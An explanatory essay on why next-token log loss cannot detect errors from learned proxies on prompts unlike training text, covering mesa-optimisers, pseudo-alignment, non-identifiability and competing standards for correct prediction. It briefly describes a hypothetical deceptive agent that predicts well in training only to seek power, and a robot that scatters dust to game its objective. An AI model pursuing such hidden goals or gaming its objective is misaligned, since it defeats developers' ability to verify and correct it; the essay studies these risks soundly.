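# When a language model's learned proxy for prediction fails on prompts unlike its training text

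## Prediction as a training goal, and proxies for it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. This task is called next-token prediction. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. People then use the trained model on other kinds of text, including questions typed into a chat window, text about subjects that hardly anyone had written about, long passages of the model's own output, and sometimes strings that researchers found by searching for inputs that make it fail.

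Training on web text does not directly check a model's predictions on prompts unlike that text. The model may have learned to predict well in general, or it may have learned a proxy that merely coincides with good prediction on the training text. The difference shows only on prompts where the two lead to different predictions.

### Next-token prediction and log loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the task with the prefix "So long and thanks for". A prefix is the text on which the model conditions its prediction. In their simplified example, only four tokens can follow. The penalty for the prediction, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalties below use natural logarithms.

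| Next token | Probability from the model | Log loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The penalty is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty over all the positions in a batch of text. At every position the model receives the real preceding text, regardless of what it predicted earlier, so during this stage it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

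Log loss rewards accurate probabilities and penalizes overconfident ones. If the four tokens follow this prefix 44, 33, 15 and 8 times in a hundred, the model in the table has an average loss of 1.21. A model that put 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the others would have almost no loss when "all" came up, but its average loss would be 2.59. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average loss, which is still 1.21 because the text itself is uncertain.

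Developers still treat this number as a central measure of a model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put the average log loss on internal company code held out of training at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. He does not expect any model to reach 0, which would mean predicting the code with certainty. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi objected that a different dataset, or a different way of cutting text into tokens, gives a different score.

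Log loss is an average over a particular body of text. We can treat the training corpus as a sample from a probability distribution over texts, called the pretraining distribution. Log loss on fresh text from that distribution can show whether a model has merely memorised its corpus, but it shows much less about how the model handles off-distribution prompts, which have zero or very small probability under the pretraining distribution.

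### Base models and assistants

A base model has had only this training. To make an assistant, developers add two further stages, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, still using log loss. In preference alignment, it trains to produce the responses that raters, usually people, have marked as better.

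An assistant treats a line asking for a poem about cats as a request, but a base model predicts what tends to follow such a line in documents that contain it, and a poem is only one possibility. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) found that a finished assistant can still behave like a base model in this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings of a Python notebook file, as though the request were text stored in one. This is not an unreasonable guess about where on the web the sentence might appear.

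Predicting text well can require considerable ability. Marks and colleagues point out that to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model has to do the multiplication, and to continue a story about two rivals for a job, it has to represent what each believes and wants. Low loss on varied text is therefore good evidence of a model's ability, but weaker evidence about what its internal computation aims at, if anything.

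### Learned optimisers and the red door

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimised it to do so, but the cap itself optimises nothing. Most image classifiers are likewise not optimisers, but a chess program that searches through lines of play is.

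Gradient descent is an optimiser too, and the criterion it works towards is the base objective. In pretraining that is low log loss. Gradient descent might happen upon a network that runs a search of its own, and then there is a learned optimiser with a learned objective (Hubinger and colleagues say "mesa-optimiser" and "mesa-objective", from the Greek for "below"). No programmer writes the learned objective down. They summarise its relation to the base objective in two lines:

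θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and π_θ the behaviour they produce. In the first line, training chooses parameters by how the resulting behaviour scores on the base objective, O_base. The second line expresses the assumption that the learned optimiser behaves as well as possible according to its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects the score only through behaviour, so two learned objectives that lead to identical behaviour in training get the same score.

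Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are equivalent in training. Suppose the agent is then tested in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the blue door, it is robustly aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. If it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agree on past training data but not on all the data it might meet. The pseudo-aligned agent can still navigate mazes as well as before, but it uses that skill to reach the wrong place.

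In this example "red" is a proxy for "door". Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Pursuing this objective keeps floors clean during training, but in use the robot might scatter the dust again so that it has more to sweep. They describe other sources of pseudo-alignment besides proxies. A network may be unable to represent the base objective exactly, or it may behave well only because it reasons badly about how to achieve its own objective.

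Training may settle on a proxy partly because the data often fit many objectives equally well, and only some of them are the intended one. The 2019 paper gives an example in which a proxy can survive even though the training environment contains enough information to tell it from the real objective. Pressing a button always turns a lamp on ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective counts only whether the lamp is lit. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can. Someone watching the rewards could work out from the ten-second delay that the objective counts light, but selection on behaviour cannot use the delay to choose between the agents, because they do the same thing.

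Proxies can also save computation. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Hubinger and colleagues argued all this from theory and trained no such agents. They expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser without a precise definition of the term.

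### What a language model might be inside

A proxy is a goal or rule inside a language model that yields good predictions on training text but isn't the goal of predicting well. For example, most published sentences are grammatical, so a model that favoured grammatical continuations would lower its loss somewhat. It would do badly on a language learner's forum posts or a transcript of halting speech, where the most likely next word is often ungrammatical. The web contains plenty of both, so training on web text penalises this crude proxy. A subtler proxy, such as a goal of being as grammatical as the text so far, could predict those cases well and fail on rarer ones.

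The grammar-loving agent is one entry in a list that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, drew up of what a capable language model might be. The list ends with "etc.", so they do not offer it as complete:

1. an agent that minimises its log loss;
2. an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run, and might accept a poor prediction now to make later ones easier;
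3. a deceptive agent that seeks power in the world and predicts well in training only as a means to that;
4. a general inductor, which weighs many hypotheses about what process is producing its data;
5. a predictive model of the world with a fixed "camera", their word for the route by which events become web pages and then training text;
6. a jumble of heuristics, or rules of thumb, with no overall design;
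7. a token-transition model, which captures only which tokens tend to follow which;
8. a simulator of humans, which chooses one person at a time from a stock of them and imitates that person;
9. a proxy-aligned agent, which optimises something like grammatical correctness.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that training produces a predictive model of the world, and most of their paper is about how one might use such a model safely. But they write that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

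In the fourth part of the paper, as posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Hubinger (as evhub), Jermyn and colleagues (2023) drop the last four entries from the list. Their focus there is on models that predict well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. They drop heuristics because predicting people should take some optimisation, and the token-transition model and the simulator of humans because good prediction requires a model of the wider world. They also exclude the proxy-aligned agent because, they argue, pursuing a proxy should eventually produce worse predictions than aiming at prediction itself, so further training could remove the proxy.

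Three years later, Marks and colleagues described several views of what underlies an assistant, and were unsure which is closest to the truth. One extreme view is that an alien agent merely plays the part of the assistant. The opposite extreme is that something like an operating system runs simulated characters and has no aims of its own. An intermediate view is that a "router" has just enough agency to choose which character appears.

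One of their experiments included a base model. They wrote prompts in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and measured the probability of each outcome as the next token. The finished assistant strongly favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, in one case giving 88% to heads and 1% to tails. Its base model typically gave about 50% to each. This is some evidence that the base model lacks strong preferences, at least of the kind this test can detect.

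### Proxies that are not goals

A proxy does not have to be a goal that the model pursues. It can be a set of rules in a network that optimises nothing. For example, a model might learn to predict whatever usually follows the last four words. This rule does fairly well on ordinary prose, but it fails when a familiar phrase appears in a setting that changes what should come next.

Simple rules can account for a surprising amount of what language models do. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved stages of training from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, built on three different architectures. They asked how well three heuristics explain the probability that a model gives to a word:

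- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the few words before it (its n-gram probability);
- how close its meaning is to that of the context.

Together these explained up to 98% of the variance. As training went on, the models' predictions tracked longer and longer runs of preceding words.

That correlation does not show that the network computes these rules. The test sentences came from web text outside the models' training data, and the heuristics are informative on such text, so a model that predicted well without relying on them would also agree with them much of the time. Michaelov and colleagues do cite other work that found circuits for two-word sequences inside some of the same models. The rules also cannot all be this crude. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that any account in terms of heuristics must allow for mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads, which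 find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

Better evidence would come from a case where researchers know the right underlying rule and can see that a model lacks it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes such a test for a model of orbital mechanics. Researchers give the model a small amount of new information and look at how it extrapolates. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should tend towards Newton's force vectors. Instead, the models behaved as if they had developed "task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize". The study concerns orbits rather than text, but it shows how a proxy can exist without any goal.

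The difference between a goal and a bundle of rules matters once a model gets prompts unlike its training text. A learned optimiser with the wrong objective may pursue it competently, like the maze agent that walks straight to a red object, while a bundle of rules may give answers that serve no consistent purpose. However, log loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so most of the argument about proxies holds in both cases. If a model's proxy already gives the right probabilities on every passage in its corpus, training on more of that text can't correct the proxy.

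## Why loss on training text cannot see some errors

A corpus is finite, so fresh text from the pretraining distribution will contain passages the corpus lacked. Training on more of this text might therefore reveal errors in a proxy that had fitted everything so far. The probability of this depends on how often the text contains a prefix on which the proxy fails, and we can derive the exact relationship.

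### Average loss, prefix by prefix

Suppose we draw a text from the pretraining distribution and pick a random position in it. Write P(s) for the probability that the prefix there is s. Let p(x|s) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x|s) the probability that the model gives it. The average log loss is

L(q) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_x p(x|s) · (−log q(x|s))

Subtracting L(p), the loss of a model that predicts the true probabilities, leaves the excess loss, the part that better prediction could remove:

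L(q) − L(p) = Σ_s P(s) · KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) is the KL divergence, the model's extra loss at that prefix. It is zero if p and q match and positive otherwise. For the overconfident model in the "So long and thanks for" example, it was 2.59 − 1.21 = 1.38 nats (the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). If that prefix came up once in a million positions, the overconfidence would add 0.00000138 nats to the average loss.

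A prefix with P(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the model's predictions after it do not affect the loss. More generally, if a set of prefixes has total probability d and the KL divergence on each is at most M, the set adds at most d × M to the average loss.

The bound is useful only if M is finite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where M is infinite. Suppose a coin rarely lands heads, and someone flips it too few times to see a head. The model that best fits those flips gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected log loss on future flips is infinite. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, which keeps M finite, though it may be large.

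### A rare error in numbers

Suppose a set of prompts has total probability d = 10⁻¹², and the model's error on each of them is 10 nats. With an error that large, the model would give a token that was certain to come next a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. But the set adds only 10⁻¹² × 10 = 10⁻¹¹ nats per token to the average loss.

Suppose a developer measures the loss on 10⁹ tokens of fresh text. Loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about 3 nats, so if the tokens were independent, the measured mean would be accurate only to about 3/√10⁹, or roughly 10⁻⁴ nats. Tokens in the same document are related, so the real accuracy would be somewhat worse. The error's contribution to the loss is ten million times smaller than the noise, and the developer would need about 10²³ tokens to reduce the noise to the same size.

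The developer could remove most of the noise by comparing two models on the same text. If the models differ only on these prompts, their losses are the same on every other token. However, a test set of 10⁹ tokens has about a one in a thousand chance of containing any of the prompts, so the two models would almost always get identical scores. A training run of 10¹³ tokens would contain about ten such prompts.

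The same difficulty arises at much higher probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers how often a model ranks a particular next token first, over inputs drawn from a given distribution. Plain sampling is infeasible when that probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for triggering inputs and then reweight them often find none, so they estimate the probability as zero.

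d is the probability of the whole set of prompts, not of a single prompt. The distinction matters because almost any long sentence is extremely rare by itself. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) uses a trained GPT-2 model as the true source of an artificial language, so the exact probability of every sentence can be computed. An unremarkable thirteen-word sentence about fisheries and a financial crisis had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A model could get that one sentence badly wrong with no measurable effect on its loss, but its loss would be very high if it got new sentences wrong in general, because rare sentences together make up a large share of the language.

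Still, a model can have an acceptable average loss and make errors on rare sentences. LeBrun and colleagues trained new models on a million sentences from the artificial language and tested them on 500,000 others. The models gave the test sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones, and gave ill-formed sentences too much. One model learned almost exactly the right probabilities for its training sentences after about five passes through them, but its error on the test sentences never reached zero. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

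### Averages inside a single text

Average loss can also hide a mistake within one long text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, copies strings of bits. They proved that if a transformer with a common type of position encoding copies ever longer stretches of some infinite string with high confidence, then flipping one bit in a long enough stretch barely changes its output. The model therefore reproduces the original bits and gets the flipped one wrong.

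Only one of the N tokens in that copy has a large loss, so as N grows, the average loss on the faulty copy approaches the average loss on the correct one. If the model copied the original with certainty, both averages approach zero. The gradient on the faulty copy also shrinks, because the wrong token's contribution is averaged with near-zero contributions from the others. When the researchers compared a row of zeros with the same row ending in a one, they saw the same trend in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

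We might avoid these problems by measuring the worst errors instead of the mean. Chen and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, the coverage profile, which is the probability of drawing a response that is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. On a graph reasoning task, they found that KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The saved model with the lowest KL divergence did not have the best chance of giving a correct answer within N attempts.

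Coverage can therefore expose errors that a mean dilutes. But it's still a probability over prompts from the data distribution, so a set of prompts with total probability d can change it by at most d. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about behavioural tests. If two hypotheses about a model imply the same behaviour in every situation evaluators test, more data from those situations cannot distinguish between them.

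### Different models with the same loss

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single it out from the alternatives. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models are not identifiable by their loss, and they distinguish three forms of the problem.

**Functional non-identifiability** arises when two models give the same probability to every complete text but predict differently after some prefix. This can happen only if the prefix has probability zero. Otherwise, the probability of the next token must equal the probability of the prefix plus that token, divided by the probability of the prefix alone. When the prefix has probability zero, this division is 0/0, so the probabilities of complete texts don't determine the prediction. Calling such a prediction an error requires some other standard of correctness.

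When every prefix has some probability, however small, exactly one set of predictions reaches the minimum loss. But a loss within ε of the minimum does not guarantee that a model has a given property of the true distribution p if that property is **ε-non-identifiable**. This means that some distribution q lacks the property even though KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

**Parameter non-identifiability** means that networks with different weights can make the same predictions on every input. No prompt can distinguish such networks, although they may respond differently to further training. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) illustrates that models whose predictions are close, but not identical, can also have very dissimilar internal representations.

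Reizinger and colleagues illustrate ε-non-identifiability with in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might pair "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", and then name a third person. The model has to infer that the task is to give that person's nationality.

The setting comes from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. The training text is drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each document has a hidden concept that governs how an unseen state changes from one token to the next, and the state determines the token. A prompt consists of n examples, written S_n, with a delimiter token after each, followed by a test input x_test. The correct answer is the most probable output under p_prompt, the distribution that generated the examples. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor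 of the training text gives this answer its highest probability once n passes some threshold n₀.

The proposition of Reizinger and colleagues is that near-perfect predictors need not do so. For every ε > 0 there is a number n₁ ≥ n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₁, some distribution q_n satisfies both of these conditions:

KL(p ‖ q_n) ≤ ε

argmax_y q_n(y | S_n, x_test) ≠ argmax_y p_prompt(y | x_test)

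To prove this, they copy p everywhere except after prompts with exactly this structure and n examples. Suppose that p gives its two most probable answers the probabilities a₁ and a₂. In q_n, the leading answer gets (a₁ + a₂ − δ)/2 and the runner-up gets (a₁ + a₂ + δ)/2, where δ is tiny. The runner-up is now just ahead, so q_n answers wrongly. Reizinger and colleagues bound the cost of the change by

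KL(p ‖ q_n) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) · c₂ⁿ

The error at each altered prompt is at most about log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ordinary documents seldom have delimiters at such regular intervals, so the total probability of altered prompts with n examples is at most c₂ⁿ, where c₂ is a number below 1 that limits the chance that the hidden state moves to a delimiter at any given step. These prompts therefore add at most the product of the two bounds to the loss, which has the same form as d × M. If c₂ were 0.5, prompts with thirty examples would add less than 10⁻⁹ nats to the loss for the entire text.

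The proposition gives a different model q_n for each n, and each q_n could still learn perfectly well from any other number of examples. We could make all the changes at once to get one model that fails for every n from n₁ upwards. The same bounds would then form a geometric series, so the total increase in loss would be at most about 0.69 · c₂^n₁/(1 − c₂), which is still tiny when n₁ is large.

This shows that such models exist, but not that training would ever produce one. Real language models do learn in context, including fairly small ones whose loss is only near the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this may be due to inductive bias, meaning that the architecture and training method favour some functions that can learn in context over others that fit the data about equally well.

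### Strings of a's and b's

In another experiment, the impossible prompts are easy to list. The training text consisted of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: the counts of a and b match, and no a follows a b. No string that obeys both rules can begin with "abaa", so that prompt has probability zero. A model can still complete it in a way that obeys the first rule, for instance by adding two b's.

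Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on all such strings up to 256 symbols long. They then tested it on the 251 of 256 possible eight-symbol prompts that cannot begin a valid string, and counted how often the finished string had equal numbers of a's and b's. For the ordinary model, this happened 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds.

Two further sets of models trained on the same strings plus impossible prompts with completions. Each completion left one more of one symbol than of the other in the harmful version, and made the counts equal in the helpful version. The extra loss applied only to the completions, so the models did not learn to expect the impossible prompts.

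| Training | Loss on held-out valid strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With harmful extra data | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With helpful extra data | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ slightly, and the model with the best score happens to have the lowest loss. But a model that always breaks the rule and one that usually follows it differ in loss by only 0.0024 nats. The test strings contain no impossible prompts, so the loss on them cannot measure what the model learned from the extra data.

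This tiny artificial language, unlike web text, has a sharp border between possible and impossible prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which prompts had probability zero and could set a rule for scoring them.

### Testing for an error and correcting it

The ordinary model's score rose from zero before training to 43.7% after it, although the training text contained no impossible prompts, so training on one set of prompts can change behaviour on another. More training may or may not correct an error that a held-out loss cannot test for.

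Correction depends on the gradient of the loss:

∇L = −Σ_s P(s) Σ_x p(x|s) ∇log q(x|s)

A prefix with probability zero contributes nothing to this sum either. But one set of weights produces the predictions after every prefix, so a step that improves the prediction after one prefix usually alters the predictions after others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for the effect of one small training step. If the model trains on prompt x with the answer y, the change in its log probabilities at another prompt x′ is approximately

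Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π is the model's probabilities and η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores at x. Under log loss, this is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the answer it was given. K measures how similarly the outputs at x and x′ depend on the weights, and A accounts for the model's current probabilities at x′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) says that K is fairly stable during training, while G drives the change and sets its direction.

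The correct answer at x′ appears nowhere in the formula. If the network treats the two prompts alike, the step tends to help at x′ when they call for similar answers and to do harm when they call for different ones. Training on valid strings raised the equal-count score on impossible prompts because the network treated the two kinds of prompt alike and they called for similar answers, but any errors that remained on impossible prompts did not affect later steps.

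Such side effects can be uneven, as Veličković and colleagues saw when they trained a transformer to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved the model every 100 steps. On new strings of those lengths, loss and accuracy mostly improved together. On 128-bit strings, they did not steadily improve together, and the saved model with the best accuracy had one of the worst losses.

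Once the predictions on training text are exactly right, the errors G average to zero, but random variation between batches can still change the model. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text whose minimum loss they could compute. The models' accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the loss had converged. They proved that the noise in stochastic gradient descent favours flatter minima, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the loss, and found that models at flatter minima did better on the other tasks. So training can improve behaviour that the loss doesn't measure, but nothing guarantees that it will remove a particular error.

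### How slowly correction works when d is not zero

Held-out loss is completely blind to an error, and the gradient completely unsteered by it, only when the prompts have probability exactly zero. Above zero, a large enough test would reveal the error, and the gradient does contain a term that corrects it, but the term has weight d. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work through a simplified case in which each kind of item has its own parameter. For an item with frequency d and a step size of α, gradient descent reduces the error as follows:

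error after t steps = (1 − αd)ᵗ × initial error

The error falls to 37% of its starting value after about 1/(αd) steps, so halving an item's frequency doubles the number of steps needed. Raising α doesn't solve this, because a step large enough for the rare items would make training unstable on the common ones.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter. In the simplified case, a close relative of Adam corrects rare and common items at the same speed. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. But Adam can only rescale a gradient once the prompt has appeared, and with any optimiser, training still requires about 1/d tokens for each time the prompt appears.

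A model's size partly determines what it retains from these encounters. For *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks, including comparison and modular addition, into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The rarest insertions came about once in ten batches, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Before a task appeared again, updates from ordinary text tended to undo what the smaller models had learned about it. Inserting a hundred examples every hundred batches also worked less well than inserting one in each batch, although the total was the same.

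The rate of 1/d can be too optimistic. In a simplified regression model, Huang and colleagues proved that a network with limited width keeps the features whose frequency times usefulness is highest. Even with infinite data, it leaves out a rare enough feature in favor of common ones, because doing so gives the lowest loss possible at that width.

Whether a test can detect an error therefore doesn't determine whether training will correct it. A large model might learn the right answer from the ten relevant examples in a training run of 10¹³ tokens, even though a billion-token test would almost certainly have missed the error. A small model might keep making an error that is common enough for a test to detect, because correcting it would add more loss on other text than it removed.

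The overall loss curve shows little about which predictions a model has yet to learn. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than a hundred training runs of up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off again. The smooth overall curve was the sum of many such drops, with a long tail of late ones, and some tokens were still unlearned at the end. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to samples whose tokens the model was about to learn, validation loss fell 11% faster. Changing the training distribution this way raises the effective d of the chosen text, but it can't help with prompts that the corpus doesn't contain.

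## What counts as a correct prediction on an unfamiliar prompt

To measure how far a model's prediction is from the ideal one, we first have to define the ideal. On ordinary text it is the true conditional probability p(x|s), but this is undefined (0/0) when the prefix s has probability zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that log loss doesn't determine the ideal prediction there either.

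Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* describes a proposal, associated with the philosopher Alan Hájek, for avoiding the 0/0 problem by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. On this view, p(x|s) can exist even when P(s) = 0, but the rest of the distribution doesn't determine its value.

*Conditioning using conditional expectations* defends a more general theory that allows conditioning on events of probability zero. The usual example is the event that a random point on a globe lies exactly on the equator, which we can approach through narrower and narrower bands of latitude. But a prompt is a finite string of tokens and has no such bands around it, so the theory permits any prediction after a prompt of probability zero.

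The standard for a correct prediction has to come from somewhere else, and there are at least four candidates. We can compare them on two prompts. The first is "abaa", which breaks the rule of the artificial language, where every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. The second is a news page dated 2060, given to an imaginary model trained on websites from 2015 to 2022.

### What the actual sources would write

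We could define a correct prediction as what the people or programs that wrote the training text would write next, however rarely they would write the prompt. For example, people occasionally write pages dated 2060, such as short stories, planning exercises and pages where someone mistyped 2006. A prompt with that date is therefore rare but possible, and the ideal prediction is p(x|s), the distribution of continuations x given the prompt s, which is a mixture of the ways such pages continue. Most of these pages would be fiction about the concerns of 2015 to 2022.

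The source of the a-and-b strings never writes "abaa", so we have to imagine someone forcing it to continue from there. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a story in which Bob has a language model that generates the training strings. His enemy Charlie changes a string into one that Bob's model could never have produced, and Alice has to predict how the model will continue it. There is a right answer, because Bob's model computes a next-token distribution for any prefix. But Charlie has intervened on the string, and intervening differs from observing. In Easwaran's example, measuring the tans of people who have high vitamin D is different from giving people vitamin D and then measuring their tans.

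Alice needs to know how the source works, and the training strings may not reveal it. Imagine two programs that each begin by printing a random number of a's:

- one then prints b's until the whole string has as many b's as a's;
- the other counts the a's in the opening run and stops once the string has that many b's.

The two programs print the same strings with the same probabilities. After "abaa", the first would add "bb", but the second would stop at once, because the opening run has one a and the string already has one b.

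### What a fixed camera would record

Hubinger and colleagues call the route from events to training text a "camera", which can be any operation that maps the world to data. For a language model, the camera includes scraping, filtering and tokenising web pages. A model that predicts the camera's output infers which states of the world could have led to the data so far, and uses them to predict the rest. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure is very probably there already.

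For such a model, a prompt is evidence only of what the camera recorded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a camera watching a diamond in a vault. The camera could still show the diamond after a thief had taken it, if the thief put a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens. Similarly, a page dated 2060 is evidence that a page with that date was recorded, which could happen in another year.

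The prediction then depends on when the camera stops recording. If it records "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", in Hubinger and colleagues' wording, the page must be present-day writing presented as if from the future, and this standard agrees with the previous one. If it records whatever appears on these websites at any time, the page could be real news from 2060, and the model should forecast it. Both cameras produce the same training text. Developers might steer a model towards the forecast by training it on text in date order, or by labelling every document with its true date and web address, though the model might still treat a label as possibly false.

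To explore how models of the time treated future dates, Hubinger and colleagues also asked one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but the pattern was erratic. For example, it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers weakly favoured the view that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

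A camera that copies the a-and-b program perfectly cannot record "abaa", so this standard gives no answer. Suppose instead that the camera occasionally garbles a symbol. The only opening of a valid string that differs from "abaa" by one symbol is "aaaa", so the record should continue as a string starting with "aaaa" would, perhaps with "bbbb". The finished string, "abaabbbb", would have three a's and five b's, which neither program would produce.

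### What an inductor would predict

A general inductor considers many hypotheses, possibly every procedure a computer could carry out, and reweights them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The prompt is also data, so updating on it can change the inductor's prediction a great deal.

Suppose that after training, the inductor gives a 99% probability to a collection that ended in 2022 and 1% to one that is still running. Suppose also that pages dated 2060 make up one in a billion pages from the first and one in 100,000 from the second. The prompt multiplies each probability by the corresponding frequency:

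ended in 2022: 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁹

still running: 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The running collection is now about a hundred times as probable as the other, so the inductor mostly forecasts. After "abaa", it similarly drops every hypothesis that rules out the string and keeps those that can explain it, such as garbled copying or a researcher testing the model with impossible strings.

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that treats its data as the output of a fixed, physical "camera", meaning a set process for recording the world. A model that considers a wider range of sources might take seriously the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation, and predict what the simulation would show.

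### What the simplest theory implies

Mészáros and colleagues propose a standard based on simplicity. It adapts an idea of Ray Solomonoff's, which is to consider every computable explanation of the data and give more weight to those with shorter programs. For a prompt s and training data D, the prediction is

p_R(x | s, D) = Σ_i α(i | D) · p_i(x | s)

α(i | D) ∝ 2^(−K(i)) · p_i(D)

Here K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes explanation i. Each explanation lists a next-token distribution for every prefix, including impossible ones, so the sum always has a value.

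The weights α depend on the training data but not on the prompt. If they were 99% and 1% in the example above, the prediction would be almost entirely present-day writing, the reverse of the inductor's answer. But a simplicity prior might not produce those weights. If leaving out the end date shortened the program by ten bits and both programs fitted the data equally well, the program for the running collection would get 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the other, and the prediction would again be a forecast.

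In Solomonoff's original scheme, predictions converge to the true probabilities whatever the starting weights. Mészáros and colleagues note that this fails for impossible prompts, where the choice of weights matters even with unlimited training data. K is also uncomputable, so nobody can score a model exactly against this standard. Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that the theory is consistent with following whichever rule can still be satisfied, which after "abaa" means adding "bb". But the two programs above are about equally short, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either.

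| Standard | After "abaa" | On the page dated 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sources | "bb" or nothing, depending on the program | Mostly fiction from 2015 to 2022 |
| Fixed camera | No answer if copying is perfect; perhaps "bbbb" if it isn't | Present-day writing if the camera stops in 2022; a forecast if it runs on |
| General inductor | Whatever best explains so odd a string | Probably a forecast |
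| Simplest theory | "bb", if matching counts is the shortest rule | Depends on what the end date adds to the program |

On common prompts the four standards nearly coincide, because all of them have to fit the training text.

### Prompts with a determinate answer

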